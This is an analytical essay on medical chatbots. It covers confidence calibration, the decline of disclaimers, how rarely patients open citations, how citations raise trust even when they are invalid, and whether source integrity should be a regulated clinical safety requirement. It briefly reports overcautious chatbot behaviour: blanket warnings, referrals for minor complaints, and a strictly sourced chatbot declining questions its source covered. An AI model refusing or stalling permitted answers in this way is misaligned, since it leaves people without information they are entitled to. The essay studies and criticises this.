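The model is well calibrated at 70%, slightly too modest at 50% and badly overconfident at 95%. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each by its number of answers:

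$$\frac{100}{200}\,|0.80-0.95|+\frac{60}{200}\,|0.70-0.70|+\frac{40}{200}\,|0.55-0.50|=0.085$$

The average gap is therefore 8.5 percentage points. If the developer flags every answer with confidence below 80%, the flags will cover 36 of the 56 wrong answers. The other 20 will reach patients with no flag and a stated confidence of 95%.

The developer could display 80% whenever the model reports 95%. That would be more honest, but it wouldn't help anyone tell the 20 wrong answers in that group from the 80 right ones. Even perfectly calibrated confidence can be useless for deciding which answers to flag. A model that reported 72% confidence for all 200 answers would have a calibration error of zero, since 144 of them are correct, but every answer would have the same score.

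Developers also need to test calibration on the questions that patients ask, because a model that is well calibrated on average across medicine may still be overconfident about doses. Even perfect calibration covers only one of the five reasons for a flag. For example, a model's 99% confidence about the NHS's advice on ibuprofen may be justified even though the model has no information about this patient's kidneys.

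### What chatbots show now

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025), the best-known count of medical disclaimers, found that they had almost disappeared. The researchers put 500 patient questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

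The 2022 baseline is weak because it comes from only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sharma and colleagues also defined disclaimers narrowly, counting statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" but not advice to see a doctor. The uneven use of disclaimers across subjects is perhaps more worrying than the decline. In 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medicine safety and interactions, the category that covers the ibuprofen question.

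A wider definition gives nearly the opposite result. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patient questions to four models in July 2025. They graded the 908 answers on a five-point scale, from no disclaimer to an urgent instruction to get medical help. Of these answers, 97% advised seeing a professional in some circumstances. The advice became stronger as the questions became more urgent, and only four of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions lacked a clear instruction to see a professional. GPT-4o did most of the grading and agreed only moderately with doctors on some models' answers, so these proportions are approximate.

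Both results can be true of the same chatbots. Models had largely stopped saying they weren't doctors but still told people to see one. The referral is more useful to a patient than the disclaimer because it gives them something to do. Neither count measured whether the answer explained why the patient should see a doctor.

In newer measurements, the rate of disclaimers varies with the kind of question. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of low back pain, found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included them in every written answer and in none of the image answers. The study had only 50 image answers, and images don't always have this effect, since the older models in the hip X-ray study included disclaimers 60% to 97% of the time.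 Still, a patient who uploads a scan may not see the usual warnings.

Chatbot answers include disclaimers more often than dates. In *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* (2026), Wang, Yin and colleagues asked five chatbots 20 questions each in January 2026. Of the 100 answers, 37 attributed any information to a source, 13 gave any indication of when the information was from, and none disclosed authorship or conflicts of interest. The raters saw only the text of each answer, so they would have missed links or notices elsewhere on the screen. *Accuracy, readability, and health information quality of AI chatbot responses* (2026) found a similar weakness in answers about fasting with kidney disease. ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 4.2 and 4.4 out of 5 for mentioning areas of uncertainty, but about 3 for making clear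 when the information was produced.

Wang and colleagues propose adding four fixed fields to every answer: the sources used, an "as of" date, a disclosure of the system's maker and limits, and a note on "what this answer is (and is not)". The date would flag old information, and the note could mark an answer as general. These fields would improve on a standard disclaimer, but none is meant to flag weak evidence or a missing fact about the patient, so answers would still need specific flags for those.

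The position of a flag matters as well as its wording. The Guardian reported in February 2026 that Google's AI Overviews showed no disclaimer with the medical advice people saw first. To find it, they had to click "Show more" and read to the end, where it appeared in smaller, lighter type. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* carries the report and Google's reply. A Google spokesperson did not dispute where the disclaimer appears, but said the summaries themselves often mention seeking medical attention when appropriate. This defence is reasonable if the advice is specific, because a warning beside the risky statement is better than one at the foot of the page, but it relies on the model to include the advice every time. Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wants the disclaimer at the top, in the same size type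 as the rest of the text.

### Products that read the patient's records

ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare can take some of the missing facts from a patient's records. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, OpenAI and Anthropic still say the products are not for diagnosis or treatment. The firm expects people to trust these products more than older health websites because the answers are personal.

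A patient's record can include information the patient doesn't know. If it lists kidney disease that no doctor has told the patient about, a chatbot that reads the record would give a safer answer about ibuprofen than one that asks the patient.

Patient records have gaps, and a chatbot can easily mistake missing information for a sign that the patient has no problem. Records rarely list medicines bought in a shop, and about one in four people who used Kidney Care UK's online risk checker regularly took shop-bought painkillers. A record may come from only one of a patient's clinics. It may also be out of date, listing ramipril that the patient stopped taking in the spring or a kidney test from three years ago. If nobody has tested the patient's kidneys, a record that shows no kidney disease is weak evidence that they are healthy.

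The general advice doesn't become personal because the chatbot knows the patient's name and medicines. A personal answer combines a published rule, a fact from the record and a conclusion that the model draws from the two. Separate footnotes would keep these apart, as in this made-up example:

> Your record lists ramipril, last prescribed in March 2026 [your GP record]. People who take it should speak to a doctor before using ibuprofen [NHS]. I found no kidney test from the past two years, and your record may not show medicines you buy yourself. Are you taking anything else?

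The patient can check the rule on the NHS page and correct the record if it is wrong. No published page supports the conclusion about this patient, so the chatbot shouldn't add a footnote implying that one does.

A drug interaction check can be correct in general but overlook facts about the patient. In *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025) describe a hypothetical doctor who asks a model about two common drugs. The model correctly reports no major interaction, but doesn't account for the patient's kidney function. A chatbot that reads patient records could make the same mistake if it retrieves the medicines list but not the blood tests. A flag should therefore list the parts of the record the chatbot used.

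Products that use personal data also make other errors. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which Google's health agent outperformed Gemini on personal health tasks, but 17% of the agent's summaries had safety gaps.

### Whether constant warnings make answers useless

Critics of medical disclaimers rightly argue that if a chatbot attaches the same warning to every answer, patients can't use it to tell a risky answer from a safe one. Results from Reis and colleagues suggest chatbots are already close to this. Their two reviewers judged online advice to be enough, at least at first, for 77 of the questions, but three of the four models still told most of those patients to see a professional. Following that advice would fill surgeries with minor complaints, and people who can't easily get an appointment would learn nothing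 from it.

*Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* (2026) found that disclaimers and refusals depended more on changes to the chatbots than on the patient's complaint. *But it sounded confident* (2026) found only a modest and inconsistent link between disclaimers and people's willingness to seek a second opinion.

These are good arguments against uniform warnings but not against selective flags. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers need a flag. If it puts a warning on all 1,000, each answer has a 10% chance of needing one, the same as with no warnings. If it instead flags 120 answers, and 85 of them need it, the patient can act on the difference between a flagged answer, which has a 71% chance of needing the flag, and an unflagged one, which has a less than 2% chance.

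It is harder to flag uncertainty selectively when it is common. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, cites an analysis of 1,567 treatments from Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of medical research. Only about one in ten treatments had high-certainty evidence for its main outcome, while 34% had low-certainty and 24% very low-certainty evidence. McNeil founded a company that sells health evidence, so he has an interest in the subject, but the figures come from published research. If these treatments are typical of those patients ask about, a flag for low or very low certainty would appear on 58% of answers about treatments, and readers would soon stop noticing it. It would be better to state the uncertainty in the sentence itself. "This may help, but the trials were small" takes no more room than a confident claim, and the chatbot can save a separate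 flag for cases where the patient needs to do something.

Selective flags also carry a risk that uniform warnings don't, because a patient who is used to seeing flags may assume that an answer without one is safe. In the example, 15 answers needed a flag and didn't get one. Developers can limit the harm by always flagging answers on a short list of dangerous subjects, whatever the model's confidence. Ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets belongs on that list, at least until the tablets are identified.

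## What patients do with citations and warnings

Developers show sources partly so that patients can check an answer. This protects patients only if they notice the source, open it, understand it, judge whether it supports the answer, and act differently if it doesn't. Most people seem not to open the source, but a citation can still raise their trust in the answer.

### Five steps from a footnote to a safer decision

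The made-up footnote cites the NHS page on ramipril for "It is safe to take ibuprofen with ramipril". To avoid being misled, the patient has to see the footnote, tap it, read down to the line about painkillers, realise that it doesn't support the answer, and put the ibuprofen back.

Losses at each step multiply. Suppose 80% of patients notice the footnote, 10% of those open it, 80% of those understand the page, 60% of those spot the mismatch, and 80% of those act on it:

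$$0.8\times 0.1\times 0.8\times 0.6\times 0.8\approx 0.03$$

Only about three patients in 100 avoid the error. Even if every other step worked perfectly, only 10 in 100 would avoid it. Clearer source pages would help very few patients unless more patients opened them.

### Whether patients see a source and open it

The answer often has no source to open. The analytics firm Similarweb found a citation in 6.8% of ChatGPT answers in May 2026, up from about 1.3% in June 2025, according to Search Engine Journal. The rate for health answers was lower.

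Some layouts also hide the sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) notes that on a phone, Google's AI Overviews may show no sources until the user taps "Show more". Researchers at the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, and only 1% of visits to those pages led to a click on a source cited in the overview.

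People who saw an AI Overview clicked on ordinary search results less often (8% of visits, versus 15% without one) and were more likely to stop browsing altogether (26% versus 16%). These differences remained after controlling for query type and each person's habits, though an observational study can't show that the overviews caused them.

The 1% figure covers searches on every subject, including many where users had no need to check the answer. It is also slightly too low, because it includes clicks on only the first three sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports that 88% of the overviews cited three or more sources.

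Most other estimates are higher, especially when researchers ask people about their habits instead of watching them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) recorded when people moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) observed 12 students using nine chatbots. MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* describes a leaked OpenAI file on clicks.

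Two surveys relied on self-reports. For *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), the Reuters Institute asked people in 27 countries about news. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a British study that Ipsos ran for a publishers' trade body, which has an interest in showing that its members lose readers to chatbots.

| Source | What it measured | Result |
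|---|---|---|
| MarTech | Clicks per display of ChatGPT links to one publisher's page | 0.69% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Visits to pages with an AI Overview that led to a click on a cited source | 1% |
| Ding and colleagues | Answers with citations where the reader moved the mouse over one | 9.8% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Click rate for ChatGPT, the highest of nine chatbots | About 12% |
| Reeves | ChatGPT users who say they would click at least one media link in an answer | 26% |
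| Reuters Institute | People who use chatbots for news and say they always or often click through | Roughly four in nine |

None of these figures is specific to health, and people may check more carefully when they are ill. But the students in Ouyang and Narechania's study were told to judge whether each answer was accurate, and they still opened few sources. People also seem to overestimate how often they click. In the Ipsos study, 34% said they would click at least one media link on a Google page with an AI Overview, far above the 1% of visits that Pew recorded, although the two studies measured different things in different countries.

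A trusted name may make people less likely to check. About a third of users in the Ipsos study felt no need to click if they completely trusted the source, and a similar share felt no need if they completely distrusted it. A patient who trusts the NHS may therefore be unlikely to open a cited NHS page and notice if it doesn't support the answer.

### What they find on the page

Patients who open a source often find little to help them judge it. *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues, 2026) examined the 615 working sources that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro cited in January 2026 when given 100 common health questions and asked for links. About three-quarters came from established institutions such as hospitals, government bodies and Wikipedia. But 64.7% named no author, 70.4% had no statement that a medical expert had reviewed them, and 40.7% were undated or from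 before 2020.

Readers who rely on these signs could also choose the wrong source. Commercial health sites displayed a medical review statement 71.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for government pages and 11.4% for journal articles. Journals have their own peer review, so they have little reason to add such a statement. A patient who took the statement as a sign of quality would usually prefer the commercial site.

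Judging whether a cited page supports the answer is harder still, because the patient has to compare the two. Trained reviewers often disagree about whether a medical article supports a claim, so a patient who is ill or worried will probably miss some mismatches.

### Whether citations raise trust by themselves

Ding and colleagues ran their experiment in March 2024 with 303 people, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. Each person saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. For some of those with citations, the software replaced the relevant links with random ones from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

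| Citations | Mean trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

One citation raised trust by about as much as five. The researchers concluded that the gain held even when the citations were random, but their figures only weakly support this. After they allowed for age, education and other differences, relevant citations added 0.394 points and random ones only 0.126:

$$0.394-0.268=0.126$$

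Ratings varied so much between answers that a difference of 0.126 could easily be chance.

The gap between relevant and random citations is also hard to explain. Both appeared as the same small number, and readers could tell them apart only by hovering over it, which they did for fewer than one answer in ten. Most of the gap must therefore come from answers whose citations readers didn't check. Chance differences between the groups are a likely cause, especially since the analysis treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people. Treating the ratings this way also makes the overall effect of citations look more certain than it is.

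Li and Aral (2025) provide much stronger evidence in *Human Trust in AI Search*. They randomly assigned 4,927 people, chosen to represent American adults, to see answers with or without links. Some links were valid, and others were broken, invalid or invented. Links raised trust and made people more willing to share the answer, and it made no difference whether the links were valid. The effect was larger among people with less education.

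The answers were real Google AI Overviews, mostly on policy questions such as gun control, though one was about how often adults need vaccines. The study shows that a fake link makes an ordinary answer more convincing, but not how many people would believe a dangerous medical claim because of one.

In Ding and colleagues' study, people who checked citations trusted the answers less, while Li and Aral found that people who trusted AI search more clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results. Some people probably click because they doubt an answer and others because they want to read more. Checking a random citation did not lower people's trust in the chatbot's later answers, so a reader who finds one bad citation may still accept the next.

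### Whether people can spot a false answer

Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, asked whether users can recognise false content in medical GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that anyone can publish in OpenAI's store. They compared the accuracy of 1,000 popular medical GPTs with the number of conversations and reviews each had, but did not test any users.

The main accuracy score had almost no relationship with the number of conversations. The correlation was −0.035, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Accuracy therefore accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in use (the correlation squared).

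This is good evidence that patients should not choose a medical GPT by its popularity, but weak evidence that they can't spot a false answer. A GPT's popularity may depend on its name or its place in the store. The researchers also measured accuracy with a single exam-style scenario, asked five times, which is a rough test of a whole GPT and would hide any modest relationship between popularity and accuracy.

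People who check a chatbot's answer can still miss its errors. In the experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but many still relied too heavily on the chatbot. Some checked its answer by asking it again, and others stopped as soon as one other source agreed. Even people with little trust in the chatbot tended to judge later sources against its answer because they had read it first.

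Citations can help if the evidence is easy to see. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested data-analysis chatbots whose citations opened a small window showing the steps and results behind each claim. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, describes a large experiment that linked source citations to less reliance on wrong answers.

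These results don't contradict Li and Aral's, because showing readers the evidence is different from linking to it. To check an ordinary footnote, the patient has to leave the conversation and search a long page. If the chatbot instead displayed the NHS's line about painkillers beside its own claim about ibuprofen, more patients would probably notice the mismatch, though none of these studies tested this with medicines.

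### Whether warnings change what people believe

A good warning would make people reject wrong answers without making them reject right ones. Researchers call accepting a wrong answer overreliance and rejecting a right one underreliance. This made-up example shows how a disclaimer can reduce overreliance and still lead to worse decisions overall.

| | Right answers accepted, of 80 | Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | Sound decisions, of 100 |
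|---|---|---|---|
| Without a disclaimer | 76 | 18 | 78 |
| With a disclaimer | 64 | 12 | 72 |

The disclaimer prevents six people from accepting a wrong answer but leads 12 others to reject a right one. It is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be true when the wrong answer is that ibuprofen is safe, but it is less likely when the right answers people reject are warnings.

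The review describes a randomised experiment of this kind in which 400 people, advised by an AI, solved logic problems and estimated numbers from pictures. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on the model's low-confidence words, and advice that only implied the answer. All three reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the test, but they generally did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In some groups, people became more confident after making a poor decision.

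Li and Aral also tested highlighting low-confidence text in orange and high-confidence text in green. People trusted the answers less with either color. A patient might therefore doubt a sound warning simply because the chatbot highlights its confidence level.

An earlier study, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), found that people relied heavily on models' answers whether or not the answers expressed certainty. This was risky because, on average, 47% of the confident answers were wrong, though those models are now old.

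These experiments provide only indirect evidence about medical warnings. People solving a logic problem have no personal reason to be cautious, and a specific flag about the patient's own medicines may work better than the general warnings tested.

### What people do with the advice

Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people in several countries for *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*. Only 63 had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 12 had cross-checked what it told them and 30 had followed its advice, so at least 18 followed advice without reporting a check.

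With so few users, the true rates could be very different. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 11% to 30% for checking and from 36% to 60% for following the advice. The participants were also paid online volunteers who answered in May 2024, when chatbots were different.

The sample is large enough to suggest that people cross-checked chatbots less often than search engines, where the rate was 49.5%. But search engines make comparison easy by showing many pages at once. Although people seem to have checked chatbots less, they were also less likely to follow a chatbot's advice (48.4%, compared with 63.2% for search engines).

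When people described how they checked a chatbot's answers, they mentioned Google searches, established health websites, books and papers, and in one case a podcast. No one mentioned opening the chatbot's own citations. A low click rate on citations therefore doesn't prove that patients accept everything they read.

Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025), in *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior*, saw similar habits when they watched 27 people search for health information in 2024. Participants often skipped Google's AI Overviews and read the ordinary results, and they chose tools partly by how serious the problem was. But many used ChatGPT, despite doubts about its sources, because it was quick and clear.

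Larger surveys show that chatbot answers affect people's decisions about care. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 2,093 British adults, 866 of whom had used a chatbot for health advice. Of these users, 21% had at some time decided against seeking professional advice because of a chatbot's answer. The margin of error for a random sample of 866 would be about three percentage points.

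Some of those people will have had minor complaints and been right to stay at home, as King's College London acknowledges. In the same survey, 76% of health users said a chatbot had encouraged them to see a professional. The survey did not cover whether the answers had citations or what happened to the people who stayed at home.

American surveys also show that many people act without a clinician's advice. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 42% of those who had asked AI about physical health and 58% of those who had asked about mental health did not follow up with a professional. By contrast, West Health and Gallup found that more than half of users turn to AI before or after seeing a doctor, which gives the doctor a chance to correct a bad answer.

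Some people go further and change their treatment. Wardle and colleagues cite a survey in which 160 people, or 31% of those who used ChatGPT for health information, had changed medications because of it. That figure doesn't distinguish people who stopped a tablet on their own from those who first asked a doctor, or good changes from bad ones.

Even an accurate answer can lead to a poor decision. DHInsights' *Guidance for patient use of AI is in the works* (2026) describes research in which chatbots were good at identifying conditions and suggesting what to do next, but people struggled to make sense of the answers. People forgot or dismissed parts of the answer, and adding a detail partway through a conversation could change the advice, neither of which a sound citation would fix.

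Patients' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a chatbot's advice was safe. In Pew's June 2026 survey, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 95% of people who use chatbots for health consider the information at least somewhat helpful. But someone who wrongly takes ibuprofen for a headache may feel better within the hour and never connect the drug with later kidney damage.

### From a bad citation to an injury

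None of these surveys and experiments followed patients from a faulty citation to an injury, so they can't show how often faulty citations lead to injuries. The surveys recorded decisions without examining the citations, while the experiments varied the citations but measured trust rather than health outcomes.

Such injuries would be hard to count even if they were common. A patient with kidney damage might tell a doctor about the ibuprofen but not about the chatbot. If the patient mentioned the chatbot, someone would need the saved conversation to see the footnote, and would still have to work out whether the patient would have believed the answer without it.

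A randomised trial could separate the effect of a bad citation from the effect of a false answer by giving everyone the same false answer and adding a bad citation for half of them. An ethics committee probably wouldn't let participants act on the answer, so researchers would have to ask them what they would do in a hypothetical case.

Even a trial with real consequences could miss the effect. Suppose a bad citation raises the share of people who follow a dangerous answer from 48% to 52%, and one in 100 of those who follow it is injured. With 1,000 people in each group, the expected number of injuries would be 4.8 without the citation and 5.2 with it, a difference far too small to detect. Across a million such answers, the same effect would cause 400 extra injuries.

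## Whether source integrity should be a clinical safety requirement

Safety engineers often have to judge a product before anyone can count the injuries it causes. They list the ways it could cause harm, estimate how severe and likely each harm is, and require controls in proportion to the risk. A clinical safety requirement is a control that a supplier must have in place, with evidence that it works, before patients use the product.

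### The hazard method

England's health service applies this method to software through two standards. DCB0129 covers the manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that put those systems into use, such as hospitals. In August 2026 the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *All developers' guidance* still had a chapter on complying with the health service's clinical risk management standards. Neither standard covers a chatbot that people use on their own phones unless an NHS body adopts it, so for most chatbots the standards are only a voluntary model.

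Under DCB0129, a hazard is a potential source of harm to a patient. The manufacturer keeps a hazard log, which records what could cause each hazard, how severe and how likely the harm would be, which safety controls reduce the risk, and the evidence that they work. The Clinical Safety Officer, a clinician trained in the method, has to approve the result.

Severity has five grades, from minor to catastrophic, and likelihood has five, from very low to very high. A matrix assigns each pair of grades a rating from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 needs no further action, and a rating of 2 is acceptable if reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth. The manufacturer may accept a risk rated 3 only if further reduction is impractical. It must reduce a risk rated 4, and it can't release a product with a risk rated 5.

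### A hazard log entry for an invented reference

This made-up entry covers the fictional trial that "found no effect on the kidneys".

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient takes ibuprofen with ramipril and a water tablet because a false reassurance looks proven |
| Cause | The model writes a reference from memory, and the trial it names does not exist |
| Possible harm | Acute kidney injury |
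| Severity | Considerable: a severe injury to one patient, with slow recovery |
| Likelihood without controls | Medium |
| Rating without controls | 3 |
| Safety controls | Software prints references only from stored records and withholds any answer that relied on another reference. Every answer about this combination carries a flag |
| Evidence | An independent test of 3,000 references finds none invented. The flag appears in every test question on the combination |
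| Likelihood with controls | Very low |
| Rating with controls | 2 |

The table lists the invented reference under "cause" because the same hazard has other causes. A patient might take the same tablets after reading a false reassurance with no footnote. If the software deleted the fake trial but left the sentence about the kidneys, the hazard would remain, so the control in the table withholds the whole answer.

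The likelihood grades are judgements, and they depend on whose risk the log describes. Suppose that in every million health answers, 1,000 concern this combination of drugs, and 20 of those contain an invented reference. In six of the 20, the reference backs a false reassurance. Suppose also that 52% of patients follow the reassurance when it has a reference and 48% would follow it without one, and that one in 100 of those who follow it suffers a kidney injury. The number of injuries the references cause per million answers is then

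$$6\times(0.52-0.48)\times 0.01=0.0024$$

or one injury in more than 400 million answers. For any one patient, that is a negligible risk. But Microsoft reports 50 million health questions a day, and at that volume the same arithmetic gives about 44 injuries a year from one drug combination. A hazard log for a consumer chatbot therefore needs to specify whether "very low" means very low per answer or very low per year across the whole service.

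### Testing the premises

The argument for a requirement has four premises. Patients act on chatbots' answers, references make them rely more on the answers, patients can't reliably detect bad references, and suppliers can prevent bad references at a reasonable cost. The conclusion is that suppliers should have to prevent them.

There is good evidence that patients act on the answers. In the King's College London survey, about a fifth of the people who had asked a chatbot about their health had at some point decided against seeing a professional because of it.

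Li and Aral's large experiment supports the claim that references increase reliance, but it measured trust rather than reliance, mostly in answers about public policy. People may be more careful when deciding whether to take a tablet, so the claim is likely but unproven for medicines.

The premise about detection combines two claims: patients seldom open sources, and they would miss many faults if they did. There is plenty of evidence for the first claim and little for the second, but the argument depends only on the first. Teaching patients to check sources, as a critic might propose, would work for only some of them. If one patient in ten opens a footnote now and a public campaign doubled that share, eight in ten would still rely on the supplier.

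The premise about cost holds better for invented references and wrong details, most of which software can prevent cheaply. Checking whether a source supports a claim and approving sources cost more because they need human judgement.

If two clinicians check whether sources support a chatbot's statements, and each spends five minutes on each of 3,000 pairs of statements and sources, the work takes 500 hours and costs about £30,000 at £60 an hour. Repeating it every month would cost £360,000 a year. That would be a minor expense for a company with millions of users, but it could stop a small charity from offering a chatbot at all.

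### From "can prevent" to "should have to"

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs a principle about when people must take precautions. Courts have one. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand described a party as negligent if the burden of a precaution, $B$, is less than the probability of the harm, $P$, multiplied by the size of the loss, $L$:

$$B<P\times L$$

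In the made-up example, $P$ is $2.4\times 10^{-9}$ per answer. If a serious kidney injury costs the patient and the health service £100,000, then $P\times L$ is £0.00024, or about a fortieth of a penny, per answer. Looking up a record in a free database can cost less than that, but having a large model read the source may cost more. This estimate covers only one drug combination. If 100 other topics carried the same risk, a precaution costing up to 2.4 pence per answer would be justified.

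Hand's test could also support leaving the matter to the courts, but only if injured people can identify what caused their injuries. A supplier that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, yet a patient with kidney damage will rarely suspect that a faulty citation contributed to it. The supplier would almost never pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would do little to change its product. This is a strong reason to prefer a rule that applies in advance.

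### Bad footnotes under correct answers

Many faulty references do no harm. If a chatbot correctly advises a patient to ask a pharmacist but cites a real paper with the wrong volume number, the error does not make the patient less safe. A rule that treated every such error as a safety failure would push suppliers to spend money correcting author lists when they might have spent it fixing missing warnings.

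The hazard method already deals with part of this objection, because a wrong volume number would get the lowest severity rating and need no further action. But a faulty reference can still matter when the answer is correct. The link to an article on hay fever, for example, led a patient to dismiss a sound warning. So a sensible rule would count an error in a reference's details only if it stopped the reader from finding the right work.

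Invented references deserve stricter treatment even when the answer is correct, for much the same reason that airlines investigate near misses. A model that invents a study to support good advice can invent another to support bad advice, and the supplier cannot limit its inventions to harmless statements.

### Good footnotes under bad advice

More worryingly, source integrity could make a chatbot more dangerous. OpenEvidence received most of the severe safety flags in the hypospadias test, although all of its references were verifiable. A chatbot could also mislead users by accurately citing the CDC's rewritten page on autism.

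If better citations raise trust in every answer, they raise trust in the wrong ones too. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 answers are dangerous, and patients follow half of them, so that 25 people act on dangerous advice. If a new rule on sources raises the share of patients who follow an answer from 50% to 55%, the number rises to 27.5 unless the rule also removes some dangerous answers. To break even, it has to remove a share of

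$$1-\frac{50}{55}\approx 9\%$$

of them. A rule that tested only whether sources exist might not manage that, because the model could attach a real but irrelevant page to the same bad advice. A rule that also tested support would probably remove far more. On this argument, the cheapest version of the requirement, which suppliers could meet almost at once, is also the version most likely to do net harm.

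Suppliers could make the problem worse by advertising "verified sources" and implying that the advice is therefore safe. A regulator that adopted the requirement would have good reason to restrict that claim.

### People with no doctor to ask

Strict sourcing can leave people without an answer. The Japanese chatbot that answered only from a cancer centre's website gave no misinformation, but it declined nine questions that the website covered. Telling people to ask their doctor is poor advice when they can't afford one or live a day's travel away.

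The same answer can be worth giving to one person and not to another. Suppose unsourced answers are right 90% of the time, and a wrong one does five units of harm. For someone with no doctor, a right answer might be worth one unit. For someone who could get the same information from a pharmacist that afternoon, it might be worth only 0.2.

| Patient | Average value of showing the answer |
|---|---|
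| No access to a clinician | $0.9\times 1-0.1\times 5=0.4$ |
| Easy access to a clinician | $0.9\times 0.2-0.1\times 5=-0.32$ |

Under these assumptions, withholding unsourced answers harms the first patient and protects the second. Rules written in rich countries with universal healthcare will tend to be designed for the second patient.

A source integrity requirement doesn't have to stop a chatbot from answering, because it covers only the sources the chatbot shows. If the chatbot finds no reliable source, it can still give general information, flagged as unsourced, and describe the symptoms that need urgent care.

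That freedom creates a loophole, because a supplier could comply by showing no sources. Similarweb's figures suggest that ChatGPT already shows none in most answers. The rule must therefore also require any statement about a dose, a drug interaction or when to seek help to carry either a sound source or a flag that it lacks one.

### Where general information becomes a medical device

Most countries regulate software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026) explains that Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 already cover AI intended for such purposes, which include diagnosing, preventing, monitoring and treating disease. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, the maker's labels, instructions and promotional material determine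 the intended use under the law.

Whether a product counts as a medical device therefore depends heavily on how its maker describes it. A company that sold a chatbot as a way to "check whether your medicines are safe together" would probably be selling a medical device. If it sold the same model as a general assistant, with a notice that it is not for diagnosis or treatment, it probably would not be selling one, even if millions of people asked it about their medicines.

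HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that, under MHRA guidance on software that listens to consultations, products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. A mistake in a summary could still hurt someone, but the MHRA looks first at what the product is for.

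The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has a similar definition but stricter classes. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it. Britain still uses older rules that put many programs in Class I, the lowest, where makers declare their own compliance. A health chatbot could therefore need an outside assessment in France but only registration in England.

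Neither law has a rule about citations, but both require the maker of a device to manage its risks. If a chatbot qualified as a device, its maker would therefore need to address the risk of false references. The main gap is that general chatbots rarely qualify as devices.

### The American test of whether a professional can review the basis

United States law comes closer to a rule on sources. Since 2016 the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, and must support recommendations to a health care professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

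This condition depends on source integrity. A doctor can't review the basis of a recommendation if the trial it cites doesn't exist or the guideline it cites concerns a different drug. When clinicians use a tool like OpenEvidence, its developer has a legal as well as a medical reason to make sure the cited sources exist and support its recommendations.

The exclusion covers only recommendations for professionals, not patients, and its logic depends on the reader's training. A kidney specialist who sees "safe with ramipril" above an NHS page can compare the two and overrule the software, but a patient has usually come to the chatbot because they can't make that judgement alone.

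A supplier therefore can't escape regulation by giving patients the same high-quality citations it gives doctors. But software that falls outside the exclusion is a medical device only if it is intended for a medical purpose, and the makers of general chatbots disclaim that purpose. Oddly, American law encourages reviewable sources for doctors but has no equivalent for patients, who are the least able to spot a bad source.

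### State disclosure laws

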